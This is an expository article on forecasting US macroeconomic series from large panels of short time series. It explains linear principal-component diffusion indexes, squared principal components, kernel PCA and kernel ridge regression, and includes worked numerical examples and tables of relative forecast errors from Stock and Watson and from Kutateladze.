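# Kernel principal components and autoencoders for macroeconomic forecasting with short time series

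## Forecasting from many economic series and few observations

Macroeconomic forecasters try to predict quantities such as inflation, output or unemployment some months or years ahead. Statistical agencies, central banks and exchanges publish hundreds of monthly series that might help, such as factory output by industry, hours worked, building permits, interest rates and the price of crude oil, but each series has few observations. The standard US dataset starts in 1959 and gains only twelve monthly observations per series each year. Since the late 1990s, economists have often dealt with this imbalance by compressing the panel (the table of series observed over the same dates) into a few factors, unobserved variables that summarise the movements many series share, and then forecasting from those. They usually compress the panel with principal components, which is a linear method. Kernel principal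 components and autoencoders (neural networks that learn to reproduce their inputs through a narrow middle layer) can also capture nonlinear relationships. Both methods came to economics from machine learning, where a few hundred examples would be a very small training set.

Let N be the number of series, T the number of months, and $Y_{t+h}$ the target h months after month t. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), Stock and Watson forecast eight US series at horizons of 6, 12 and 24 months. For industrial production, the target was average annualised growth over the horizon, $(1200/h)\ln(IP_{t+h}/IP_t)$. Their panel held 215 series over the 480 months from January 1959 to December 1998, but their first test forecast, made in January 1970, used only the 133 months of data up to that date.

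### Why a regression on every series fails

Regressing the target on all the series at once by least squares means estimating 215 coefficients from 133 months of data. Infinitely many sets of coefficients fit those months perfectly, and they give different forecasts.

Having somewhat more months than series does not cure the problem. Let σ² be the variance of the part of the target that no series can predict. If months were independent and the predictors followed a normal distribution, the expected squared error of a new forecast would be

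$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{N}{T-N-1}\right).$$

With 128 series and 240 months, the bracketed term is 2.15. Suppose the series explain 30% of the target's variance, a large share for a macroeconomic variable. The regression's expected squared error is then 0.7 × 2.15, or about one and a half times that variance, so the historical average would be a better forecast. The formula omits serial correlation, which tends to increase the error further.

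*Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways economists have handled having many series and few observations. They either shrink the coefficients towards zero with a penalty or first compress the predictors into a few factors. When the series move strongly together, as macroeconomic series do, ridge regression, a common form of shrinkage, gives the same forecasts in large samples as using factors.

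A forecaster could also pick a few good predictors, but it is hard to know which ones. For example, most economists expect real activity to help predict inflation, but Stock and Watson asked whether the best measure of activity is the unemployment rate, capacity utilisation or the gap between actual and potential output. Pooling all the candidates avoids this choice.

### The diffusion index forecast

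The pooling rests on two equations:

$$X_t = \Lambda F_t + e_t$$

$$Y_{t+h} = \beta' F_t + \gamma' W_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

In the first equation, $X_t$ contains the values of all N series in month t, $F_t$ contains a small number r of factors, and Λ is an N × r table of loadings, the weights that link each series to each factor. The remainder $e_t$ is the part specific to each series, such as the effect of a strike, a tax change or a sampling error. The second equation forecasts the target from the factors and $W_t$, which usually contains an intercept and recent values of the target. A forecaster estimates the factors from the panel, then estimates the second equation by ordinary regression. With two factors, three lags and an intercept, that regression has six coefficients, whether the panel has fifty series or five hundred. Stock and Watson called the estimated factors diffusion indexes,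 after an older family of business-cycle indicators, and the two-step procedure took the same name.

Principal components supply the factors. The method looks for the factors and loadings that reproduce the panel with the smallest squared error,

$$V(F,\Lambda)=\frac{1}{NT}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\left(x_{it}-\lambda_i'F_t\right)^2,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the row of loadings for series i. Hold the loadings fixed for a moment, scaled so that $\Lambda'\Lambda/N$ is the identity matrix. The best factors for month t are then $\Lambda'X_t/N$, a weighted average of that month's series. Put this back into V, and the task becomes one of finding the weights that make the averages vary as much as possible over time. The solution is the eigenvectors of the N × N matrix $X'X$ that belong to its r largest eigenvalues, where X is the T × N panel. One matrix decomposition does all the work, with no iterative search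 and no starting values. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes a first principal component of this kind as its National Activity Index, an example that Kutateladze (2021) gives in *The Kernel Trick for Nonlinear Factor Modeling*.

A forecaster can compute equivalent factors from the T × T matrix $XX'$, whose entries compare pairs of months instead of pairs of series. Kernel principal components start from a matrix of the same shape. The data do not determine the factors uniquely, because rotating the factors and rotating the loadings the opposite way leaves the fit unchanged. This makes it hard to attach an economic meaning to "factor 2", but it does not affect the forecasts, because the coefficients in the second-step regression adjust to offset the rotation.

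Averaging many noisy series can recover the factor they share because the noise specific to each series largely cancels. In the simplest case, every series loads on one factor with weight 1, so the average of the series in month t equals the factor plus the average of the N series-specific terms. If those terms are independent with variance 1, their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.5 with four series and 0.1 with a hundred. The real problem is harder because the loadings are unknown. Estimating each one from T months of data introduces an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

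Bai and Ng (2002) proved in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models* that the typical distance between estimated and true factors (up to rotation) shrinks at the rate $\min(\sqrt{N},\sqrt{T})$, where $N$ is the number of series and $T$ the number of time periods. The smaller of the two therefore determines the rate. In a panel of 128 series and 800 months, that is the number of series. With only 100 months, it is the number of months, and adding more series no longer improves the rate.

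In ordinary regression, each added predictor reduces precision for a given T, whereas extra series help in the factor setting. *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Index Forecasts and Inference for Factor-Augmented Regressions* (Bai and Ng, 2006) shows that the variance of the predicted mean has one part that comes from estimating the regression coefficients and falls as T grows, and another that comes from estimating the factors and falls as N grows. If N is fixed, even a very long history would not determine the factors precisely. Neither more series nor a longer history reduces the unforeseeable shock $\varepsilon_{t+h}$, which makes up nearly all of the forecast error in large samples.

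The cancellation requires that the peculiar terms be at most weakly correlated across series, so ten near-copies of the same price index do not count as ten series. Each factor must also affect a good share of the panel. In *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, also from 2002, Stock and Watson proved that the feasible forecast converges to the forecast made with the true factors, even with small, mostly unrelated drifts in the loadings. The result does not cover a simultaneous shift in a large part of the panel, or any nonlinear compression, whose convergence needs a separate proof, usually under other assumptions.

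### FRED-MD and the preparation of the series

Most recent work uses one panel, FRED-MD. Stock and Watson took their series from a commercial database whose licence forbade redistribution, which made replication awkward, and two researchers starting from the same raw data could end up with different panels. *FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) described a free replacement, built with the data staff of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It had 134 monthly US series from January 1959, covering output, the labour market, housing, orders and inventories, money and credit, interest and exchange rates, prices and the stock market. The number changes a little as agencies discontinue series; Kutateladze's 2020 version had 128. The bank's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page lists a new version for every month up to June 2026, when the panel had roughly 800 rows.

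McCracken and Ng applied a statistical criterion to the data through 2014 and selected eight factors. The first, which mostly follows industrial production and employment, explained 16% of the variation in the panel. The second, which followed interest rate spreads and inventories, explained 7%, and the third, which followed prices, explained nearly as much. All eight together explained 48%. For 22 of the series, about nine-tenths of the variation was specific to the individual series. It is an open question how much of the panel's unexplained variation is noise and how much is nonlinear structure that these linear factors do not capture.

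The series must be made stationary before the forecaster extracts principal components, meaning that their average and variability should stay constant over time. A trending series, such as consumer prices or GDP, has no fixed mean, and its sample standard deviation keeps growing as the sample lengthens, so components of raw data tend to pick up unrelated trends. FRED-MD therefore comes with a suggested transformation for every series. Output and employment enter as monthly growth rates (differences of logarithms), while interest rates and the unemployment rate enter as monthly changes. Price indexes are usually differenced twice to give changes in inflation. The forecaster then standardises each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, because otherwise the series with the largest scale would dominate the components. Researchers also commonly treat extreme values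 as missing, such as those more than ten interquartile ranges from the median.

Choosing how to transform each series takes judgment. The decades-long fall in interest rates after 1980, for example, could be a trend or a very slow swing. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, point out that a series that keeps 99% of its value from month to month looks almost the same on a chart as a pure random walk. Yet the usual rule differences only the random walk, after which the two look nothing alike. The paper instead treats every series the same way, regressing it on its own values from at least two years earlier and keeping the forecast errors. McCracken and Ng (2020), in *FRED-QD*, a quarterly companion to the monthly panel, found that the choice of transformation can contribute substantially to forecast accuracy. When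 two studies of nonlinear factors disagree, a difference in data preparation is one of the first explanations to rule out.

### Two places where nonlinearity can enter

Both equations of the diffusion index forecast are linear, and either could bend.

The first candidate is the link from series to factors. This link was nonlinear in the old business-cycle indexes that gave the method its name. Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, who studied turning points in the 1940s, scored each series 100 if it rose, 0 if it fell and 50 if it did not move, and then took the average. Suppose output falls by 0.5% in each of a hundred industries in one month, and in another month falls by 10% in five of them and holds steady in the rest. An equally weighted linear factor is −0.5 in both months. The Burns–Mitchell index is 0 in the first and 47.5 in the second, because it measures how widely a decline has spread,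 which no weighted sum of the growth rates can do. Stock and Watson noted in closing that their own indexes, unlike the classical ones, are linear, and they put a nonlinear factor model first on their list of things to try.

The link from the factors to the target can also be nonlinear. The compression stays linear, but the effect of a given change in a factor depends on the state of the economy. In the usual example, a modest tightening of financial conditions may have little effect on inflation in calm times but a considerable effect when credit is already scarce. Chi and colleagues cite work on euro area inflation that models such interactions between inflation and financial conditions. The simplest way to allow for them is to add squares and products of the factors to the second equation.

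A nonlinear link from the factors to the target requires far less data than a nonlinear link from the panel to the factors. Three factors have six squares and pairwise products, while a panel of 128 series has 8,256. Making the second link nonlinear therefore adds only a few parameters to estimate, but making the first nonlinear means learning a curved surface in 128 dimensions from a sample too short to fit even a flat one without added constraints. Kernel principal components and autoencoders both attempt to learn this curved surface. Kernel ridge regression, a penalised regression on the similarities between months, goes from panel to target in one step and so makes both links nonlinear together.

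### How forecasters keep score

Because a flexible model can always fit the past, economists judge forecasts out of sample. Stock and Watson's exercise is still the template. For their first forecast, they standardised the series, estimated the factors, chose the number of lags and ran the regression using only data up to January 1970. They then repeated every step each month to the end of 1998, adding the new month's data to the estimation sample. Many later studies instead use a rolling window, which drops the oldest month whenever a new one is added, on the view that the economy of 1962 is a poor guide to the present. This keeps the sample short permanently. Kutateladze's windows hold 120 − h months, where h is the forecast horizon in months, so a forecast two years ahead is based on 96 months of data for more than 96 series. Both exercises use figures that agencies revised afterwards,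 so neither exactly reproduces the data a forecaster would have had at the time.

Forecasters usually compare methods by relative error, which is a method's out-of-sample error divided by a benchmark's. The next table gives Stock and Watson's relative mean squared errors for forecasts twelve months ahead. The benchmark is an autoregression, which forecasts the target from its own past alone. A relative error below 1 means the method was more accurate than the benchmark.

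| Target | Leading indicators | Diffusion indexes (with lags) |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Personal income | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Employment | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Consumer prices | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Consumption deflator | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Consumer prices without food and energy | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Producer prices | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For industrial production, the mean squared error fell by 43%, to a ratio of 0.57. Some studies report root mean squared errors instead, and on that scale the same improvement looks smaller, with a ratio of about 0.75. The estimate is imprecise, since the standard error on the 0.57 is 0.27 even with 29 years of test months. Two factors were enough for most of the gain in the real series, and one was enough for inflation. When McCracken and Ng repeated a version of the test with data through 2014, the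 first factor still helped with production and employment, but after 1990 it added nothing useful for consumer prices.

The choice of benchmark matters as much as the ratio. A nonlinear factor model may beat an autoregression only because it uses the panel. Comparing it with linear principal components on the same series, window and lags tests whether the nonlinearity helps. Some studies forecast a whole probability distribution instead of a single number. They score it by the log predictive likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability density the forecast assigned to the value that occurred. Higher scores are better.

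Recent studies disagree on whether a nonlinear compression of a hundred or so series can be learned from so few dates, and whether it improves forecasts. Kutateladze replaced linear factors with kernel factors and reported lower errors for most targets at medium and long horizons. Chi and colleagues forecast unemployment with deep neural networks and found that shrinkage was essential but nonlinearity brought only limited gains.

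## How squared and kernel principal components are built

Principal components produce nonlinear factors if the panel contains nonlinear functions of the series. Bai and Ng (2008), in *Forecasting economic time series using targeted predictors*, added the square of every series to the panel, which gave it 2N columns. The components are still weighted sums, but the sums now include squares, so a factor can reflect the size of a movement as well as its direction. Bai and Ng's 2006 working paper of the same title compares this method with two closely related ones.

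| Method | What goes into PCA | What goes into the forecasting equation | Abbreviation in Bai and Ng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic principal components | Series and their squares | Factors | SPC |
| Squared principal components | Squares only | Factors | None |
| Squared factors | Series | Factors and their squares | PC² |

The name "squared principal components" (SPC) can mislead readers. *Real-time Inflation Forecasting Using Non-linear Dimension Reduction Techniques* (Hauzenberger, Huber and Klieber, 2020) uses it for PCA on the squared variables alone.

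Squaring a linear factor also measures how far the economy as a whole has moved, while squaring the series first measures how much the individual series have moved, regardless of direction. Suppose half the series rise by one standard deviation in some month and the other half fall by one. An equally weighted linear factor and its square are both zero, but the average of the squared series is 1. PCA on the squares alone cannot distinguish a boom from a slump of the same size. Bai and Ng set aside PCA on the squares alone because they wanted to forecast inflation, not its volatility. They mention earlier work by Ludvigson and Ng on excess returns, in which the square of the first financial factor had predictive power and factors extracted from squared data were much weaker predictors.

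Hauzenberger and colleagues suggest that squaring might help with forecasting inflation because it exaggerates months with sharp movements, such as those in a recession, and flattens calm ones. A forecasting equation that also contains lagged inflation then behaves almost like an autoregression in calm times and draws on the panel in a crisis. This exaggeration is a weakness in a short sample because it gives a single extreme month a lot of weight. Over 120 months, the squares of a standardised series add up to about 120, and one month six standard deviations from the mean contributes 36 of that.

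An early version of Bai and Ng's paper also included the products of different series, which would let a factor depend on, say, credit growth and interest rates jointly. They dropped the products because the computation was heavy and the forecasts were not noticeably better. Kernels avoid the heavy computation, but including the products may still not improve the forecasts.

### The kernel trick

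Let φ be a feature map, a rule that turns the N values observed in a month into M new values called features. With two series, one such map is

$$\varphi(x)=\left(x_1^2,\ \sqrt2\,x_1x_2,\ x_2^2\right).$$

For the months x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), the features are (1, 2√2, 4) and (9, 3√2, 1), and their inner product is 9 + 12 + 4 = 25. Squaring the inner product of the original months gives the same number, since 1×3 + 2×1 = 5 and 5² = 25. For this map, $\varphi(x)'\varphi(y)$ always equals $(x'y)^2$, so anyone who needs only inner products can skip computing the features.

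A kernel is a function k(x, y) that returns the inner product of two observations' feature vectors directly from the original data, without computing the features. The number of features this avoids computing grows quickly with the number of series. Exterkate, Groenen and colleagues (2013), in *Nonlinear Forecasting With Many Predictors Using Kernel Ridge Regression*, worked with 132 series and 120 months. A constant, the series, their squares and their pairwise products make 8,911 features, but the similarities between months fit in a 120 × 120 matrix.

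Three kernels appear in the forecasting studies:

$$\text{polynomial: } (x'y+1)^d \qquad \text{radial (RBF): } e^{-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2} \qquad \text{sigmoid: } \tanh(\gamma x'y+c)$$

The polynomial kernel with d = 2 corresponds to the features that Exterkate and colleagues counted, scaled by fixed weights such as √2, so it includes the cross-products that Bai and Ng left out.

The RBF kernel, also called Gaussian, depends only on the distance between two months. It is 1 for identical months and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ controls how fast it falls; some papers write $1/(2\sigma^2)$ instead and call σ the width. The kernel has infinitely many features, which contain products of the series of every degree, damped for months far from the average. A product of degree j has a weight proportional to $(2\gamma)^{j/2}$, so a small γ favours the linear terms.

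The sigmoid kernel uses tanh, an S-shaped function also used in neural networks. Kutateladze sets the constant c to 1, so two months with an inner product of zero have a similarity of tanh(1) = 0.76. Because tanh ranges from -1 to 1, the similarity can rise from there by at most 0.24 but fall by up to 1.76. The kernel therefore distinguishes opposite months more finely than similar ones.

A function is a valid kernel if every similarity matrix it produces is positive semidefinite (has no negative eigenvalues). A feature map then exists even if nobody can write it down.

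### From similarities to factors

*Nonlinear Component Analysis as a Kernel Eigenvalue Problem* (Schölkopf, Smola and Müller, 1998) used this shortcut to run PCA on features without computing them. The paper applied the method to image recognition, where even a small picture of 256 pixels has about ten billion five-pixel products.

Stack the features of all months in a T × M table Φ, and assume for now that each column has mean zero. Ordinary PCA on this table needs the vectors V that solve

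$$\frac{1}{T}\Phi'\Phi V=\lambda V.$$

The matrix Φ′Φ is M × M, which is hopeless when M is in the billions or infinite. But the equation itself implies that V equals Φ′ times something, namely $\Phi V/(\lambda T)$. Each direction V with a nonzero eigenvalue is therefore a weighted sum of the T transformed months, V = Φ′a, and the task shrinks to finding the T weights in a. Substitute Φ′a for V, multiply both sides by Φ, and write K for the T × T matrix ΦΦ′. After a common factor K drops out, the equation becomes

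$$Ka=\lambda T\,a.$$

The weights are an eigenvector of K, whose entries are the kernel similarities between pairs of months. The factor is the projection of the transformed months on V, which is ΦV = ΦΦ′a = Ka. With the eigenvectors for the r largest eigenvalues side by side in a matrix A, all r factors are

$$F=KA.$$

Because Ka is a multiple of a, each kernel factor is a rescaled eigenvector of K. Rescaling or rotating the factors does not change the forecasts, so, as Kutateladze points out, a forecaster can use A itself.

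It remains to give the features mean zero. Standardising the series does not achieve this, since the square of a standardised series averages 1. Nobody can subtract the mean of features that nobody has computed, but the correction is possible on the similarities. If $\tilde K$ is the raw similarity matrix and $\mathbf 1_T$ is a T × T matrix with 1/T in every cell, the centred matrix is

$$K=\tilde K-\mathbf 1_T\tilde K-\tilde K\mathbf 1_T+\mathbf 1_T\tilde K\mathbf 1_T.$$

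Centering the matrix means subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix.

Kernel factors are harder to interpret than linear ones. A linear factor's loadings show which series it moves with, but a kernel factor has weights on months rather than on series. Schölkopf and colleagues also note that a direction in the feature space may not correspond to any possible set of values of the original variables.

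### Three dates worked by hand

Suppose two series have the values (1, 1) in a boom, (−1, −1) in a slump and (0, 0) in a calm month. Linear PCA finds one factor, proportional to the sum of the two series. Its values are 1.41, −1.41 and 0, and it explains all the variation in both series.

Now use an RBF kernel with γ = 0.5. The squared distance between boom and slump is 8, so their similarity is $e^{-4}$ = 0.018. The calm month is at a squared distance of 2 from each, which gives $e^{-1}$ = 0.368. The raw and centred matrices are

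$$\tilde K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.018&0.368\\0.018&1&0.368\\0.368&0.368&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad K=\begin{pmatrix}0.577&-0.405&-0.172\\-0.405&0.577&-0.172\\-0.172&-0.172&0.344\end{pmatrix}.$$

The centred matrix has eigenvalues of 0.98, 0.52 and 0. The eigenvector for 0.98 is proportional to (1, −1, 0), which is the linear factor again. The eigenvector for 0.52 is proportional to (1, 1, −2), so it gives the boom and the slump the same value and the calm month a different one. Multiplying by K gives factor values of 0.69, −0.69 and 0 for the first factor and 0.21, 0.21 and −0.42 for the second.

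Suppose the target is 1 after either extreme and 0 after the calm month, as a measure of market turbulence might be. A regression on the linear factor has a slope of zero, while a regression on the second kernel factor fits perfectly. The perfect fit is weak evidence for kernel factors, because an intercept and two factors can fit any three numbers, and the square of the linear factor would also fit perfectly. The example shows what a kernel factor can represent but doesn't show that it will forecast well.

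### What suits the method to short samples

Like linear PCA, kernel PCA needs no iterative training, so it cannot get stuck in a local optimum. A forecaster chooses a kernel, its parameter γ and the number of factors, but need not fix that number in advance, because adding a third factor leaves the first two unchanged.

Computing time depends mainly on T, so a short sample is an advantage here. Kutateladze re-estimated six models in each of 604 test months, for eight targets and seven horizons, and the script finishes within a few hours.

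More important for the statistics, linear PCA is a special case, and Kutateladze's Proposition 2.2 makes this precise. When γ is small, the RBF kernel is approximately $1-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2$, and expanding the square gives

$$1-\gamma\lVert x\rVert^2-\gamma\lVert y\rVert^2+2\gamma\,x'y.$$

Centring removes the constant and every term that depends on only one of the two months. This leaves 2γx′y, a multiple of the similarity matrix that linear PCA uses. As γ goes to 0, the rescaled kernel factors therefore converge to the linear ones, up to sign. The same holds for the sigmoid kernel with a different multiple.

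The three dates illustrate this. With γ = 0.01, the eigenvalues divided by 2γ are 3.84 and 0.04, against 4 and 0 in linear PCA. With γ = 5, the kernel similarity between any two months is close to zero, both eigenvalues are almost exactly 1, and there is no basis for ranking the factors. Between these values, γ controls the degree of nonlinearity, so a forecaster whose data are close to linear can choose a smaller γ. This protection depends on choosing γ well, which is also difficult with a short sample.

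The right range for γ depends on the number of series. With 128 standardised series, the squared distance between two unrelated months is around 256, and γ = 0.5 would give similarities of about $e^{-128}$. A usable γ is closer to 1/256.

At that setting the kernel can average out noise much as a linear factor does. Suppose each series has a specific component that accounts for half its variance, is normally distributed and is independent across series. These components then add about 128 to the squared distance between any two months, with a standard deviation of about 16. Multiplying by γ turns these figures into 0.50 and 0.06. The noise therefore reduces all similarities between different months by nearly the same proportion, and the remaining differences come mostly from the common factors.

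A flexible shape is still hard to learn from a hundred months of data. Schölkopf and colleagues tested kernel components on handwriting recognition with 3,000 training images. With 32 components, the classification error was 9.6% for linear components, 8.1% for kernel components with the best polynomial degree, and 10.8% for kernel components with the highest degree. The lowest error, 4.0%, needed 2,048 components, whereas a panel of T months has at most T − 1.

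### A month unlike any before

With an RBF kernel, months when the economy is unlike anything in the training data all get nearly the same factor values. A new month's factor values are calculated by measuring its similarity to each training month, centring those similarities with the training means, and multiplying by the eigenvectors. If the new month is far from all the training months, every similarity is close to zero, so only the centring constants remain, and they are the same for any such month.

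The next table keeps the factors from the three dates and evaluates them at booms of increasing strength.

| New month | Linear factor | First kernel factor | Second kernel factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| (10, 10) | 14.14 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A boom three times as strong as the one in the sample scores almost zero on the factor that separates booms from slumps. A slump at (−10, −10) has the same scores, 0.00 and 0.10, as the boom at (10, 10). The linear factor keeps growing in proportion to the shock, so a forecast that multiplies 14.14 by a coefficient estimated on values between −1.41 and 1.41 can be absurd. The RBF forecast therefore tends to be too moderate and the linear forecast too extreme. Which is better depends on whether the shock's effects are proportional to its size.

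Diffusion index forecasters re-estimate the factors with the new month included. A month that resembles no other then tends to produce a component of its own, large in that month and almost constant in the rest. If that component ranks high enough to enter the forecasting equation, the earlier months contain no information about its coefficient.

### What the proofs cover

For kernels with finitely many features, such as the polynomial kernel, Kutateladze adapts Bai and Ng's 2002 theorem. The rate of convergence is the same as for linear factors, with M in place of N, and the theorem allows serially correlated data. But the noise must be at most weakly correlated across features, which is a strong assumption for products. The features $x_1x_2$ and $x_1x_3$ both contain the noise in series 1, so noise does not cancel across thousands of products as it would across thousands of separate series.

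The RBF kernel needs a different proof because it has infinitely many features. Kutateladze shows that the estimated eigenvectors converge to the true ones as T grows if the monthly observations are independent, but in macroeconomic data they are not. He acknowledges this and suggests that his forecasting results indicate some convergence anyway.

Other work, earlier or later, has filled much of this gap. Ke, Li and Yao (2018), in *Nonlinear Regression Estimation Using Subset-Based Kernel Principal Components*, proved convergence for stationary data whose dependence fades with time and kernels with finitely many features, with an error in the eigenvalues of order $1/\sqrt T$. The dependence must fade faster when there are more series, but exponential fading, as in standard autoregressive models, is always fast enough. Mollenhauer, Klus and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Autocovariance Operators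 of Stationary Processes*, extended consistency to dependent data and kernels with infinitely many features, including the Gaussian. Serial correlation is therefore no obstacle in principle, but a lasting change in how the economy works still is, because both papers assume stationarity.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee accurate estimates at T = 120. Kutateladze's proof contains an explicit bound. If neighbouring eigenvalues of the RBF covariance differ by 0.1, which is generous given that all of them sum to at most 1, the bound needs about 32,000 independent months to apply with 95% probability. The true error may be far smaller, and Kutateladze notes that the inequalities behind the bound are crude.

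The sigmoid has a more basic problem, because it is not a valid kernel at every setting. For the three dates, with γ = 0.5 and Kutateladze's constant of 1, the centred matrix has eigenvalues of 0.96 and −0.19. Variance cannot be negative in any feature space, so no feature space exists at this setting, and neither the proof nor the interpretation as PCA on transformed data holds. If the constant is −1 instead, the second eigenvalue becomes +0.19 and the problem disappears.

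Lin and Lin explain the pattern in *A Study on Sigmoid Kernels for SVM*, a paper on classification. When γ is positive and the constant is sufficiently negative, the matrix is positive for all weights that sum to zero, and only these weights matter after centring. This is not guaranteed when the constant is positive. Lin and Lin also found that the sigmoid kernel was in general no better than the RBF.

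This may matter little in practice, because the factors with the largest eigenvalues are still well-defined nonlinear functions of the data, and with a small γ they are close to those from linear PCA. Although the sigmoid has the weakest theoretical support of Kutateladze's kernels, it was the most accurate for most targets.

### Similarity between dates or between series

Hauzenberger and colleagues also call their method kernel PCA, but their kernel compares series, whereas the methods described so far compare months. Their kernel matrix is N × N, where N is the number of series (K in their notation), and the entry for series i and j depends on the distance between columns i and j of the panel. They use the leading eigenvectors of this matrix as weights and multiply the original panel by them.

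Linear PCA gives the same factors whether one starts from pairs of series or pairs of months, but this no longer holds when the similarities are nonlinear. A kernel over series still produces factors that are weighted sums of the series, even though the weights are chosen nonlinearly. In the three-date example, the two series are identical, so every entry of the 2 × 2 Gaussian matrix is 1 and the only factor is the ordinary linear one. Other weights would not do better, because any weighted sum of the two series puts the calm month at zero, midway between boom and slump.

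A kernel over series transforms the correlation matrix entry by entry, because the distance between two standardised series depends only on their correlation. Under a Gaussian kernel over series, two series with a correlation of −1 are as dissimilar as possible, whereas linear PCA treats them as measures of one factor with opposite signs. Replacing an employment rate with the matching unemployment rate would therefore change the factors from the Gaussian kernel over series. It would not change the factors from linear PCA or from an RBF kernel over months, though the sign of one loading in linear PCA would flip.

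Hauzenberger and colleagues set the kernel's scale by a rule from Exterkate and colleagues that depends on the number of series. This rule is natural for comparing months, because each month has one value per series, but less natural for comparing series, which have one value per month. Their results and Kutateladze's therefore concern two different methods, and a disagreement between them would not be a failed replication.

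### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel PCA picks the directions in which the features vary most, whether or not those directions help to predict inflation. Kernel ridge regression skips the factors. It starts from a penalised linear regression on the features, which chooses coefficients g to minimise

$$\lVert y-\Phi g\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

where y contains the past values of the target, each matched with the panel h months earlier, and λ > 0 is the strength of the penalty. Some algebra turns the solution into a forecast that needs only similarities:

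$$\hat y_*=k_*'\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y.$$

Here $k_*$ is the vector of similarities between the current month and each past month, K is the matrix of similarities among past months, and I is the identity matrix. The forecast is a weighted sum of past outcomes, with weights that depend on how similar each past month is to the current month and how similar the past months are to one another.

If the target in the three-date example is 1 after both extremes and 0 after the calm month, and λ is 0.5, the fitted values are 0.63 for the boom and the slump and 0.18 for the calm month. A linear ridge regression without an intercept would give 0 for all three. For a new month at (10, 10), every entry of $k_*$ is practically zero, so the forecast is too. If the target is measured as a deviation from its mean, the forecast for an unprecedented month is therefore the historical average.

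Regression on kernel factors and kernel ridge regression use the same eigenvectors of K. Regression on r kernel factors keeps the first r eigenvectors in full and discards the rest. Kernel ridge regression keeps them all but multiplies each one's contribution by μ/(μ + λ), where μ is its eigenvalue. With centred eigenvalues of 0.98 and 0.52 and λ = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.66 and 0.51. Kernel ridge regression therefore requires choosing λ instead of the number of factors.

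Economists usually want recent values of the target in the equation without a penalty, because those are often the best predictors available. Exterkate and colleagues extended the formula for this purpose:

$$\hat y_*=\begin{pmatrix}k_*\\w_*\end{pmatrix}'\begin{pmatrix}K+\lambda I&W\\W'&0\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}y\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

where W holds the past values of the predictors that enter linearly, such as an intercept and lags, and $w_*$ holds their current values. *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?* (2020) uses kernel ridge regression with an RBF kernel to make otherwise standard forecasting models nonlinear, whether they have few predictors or many.

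Another option is to extract linear factors first and compute the similarities from those, which puts all the nonlinearity in the link from factors to target. *Kernel Ridge Regression with Predicted Feature Inputs* (2025) derives an error bound for this hybrid, with a separate term for errors in the estimated factors. *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting* (2026) applies a related model that gives more weight to past months whose factors resemble today's, however long ago they were. But this model measures similarity with an ordinary inner product of the parts of the panel that the factors explain, so its forecast is linear in the current factors. Any advantage over a plain factor regression must therefore come from something else, such as how the model weights past months or treats serially correlated errors.

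## What kernel factors have achieved in forecasting tests

Kutateladze compared kernel factors with linear ones on fifty years of US data. He took one target from each of the eight groups of series in FRED-MD and forecast it 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months ahead, using the remaining series as the panel. The 604 test months run from January 1970 to April 2020, so they include only the start of the pandemic and none of the inflation of 2021 and 2022.

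Six models forecast the target with a regression on its own lags and on current and lagged factors. For each forecast, the numbers of factors and lags were chosen with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which balances fit against a penalty for each extra coefficient. The benchmark used linear PCA. One model added squares to the panel (quadratic principal components), and another added them to the forecasting equation (squared factors). The other three used kernel factors, with a sigmoid, an RBF and a quadratic polynomial kernel respectively. The table gives mean squared errors relative to the linear benchmark for the two kernels that did well.

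| Target | Sigmoid, 1 month | Sigmoid, 6 months | Sigmoid, 12 months | Sigmoid, 24 months | RBF, 12 months | RBF, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real personal income | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Employment | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Housing starts | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Real consumption | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
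| Money stock (M1) | 1.01 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Federal funds rate | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Consumer prices | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| S&P 500 index | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Kernel factors offer no gain over linear factors one month ahead. At horizons of six months or more, the sigmoid kernel beat linear factors in all 40 combinations of target and horizon, with relative errors between 0.795 and 0.979, and the RBF kernel beat them in 37. The typical gain is modest. At 12 months, the sigmoid kernel lowered the mean squared error by an average of 9% across the eight targets, or less than 5% in root mean squared error. Kutateladze reports that one or the other of the two kernels was the most accurate of all six methods in nearly 95% of cases, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance which one to use.

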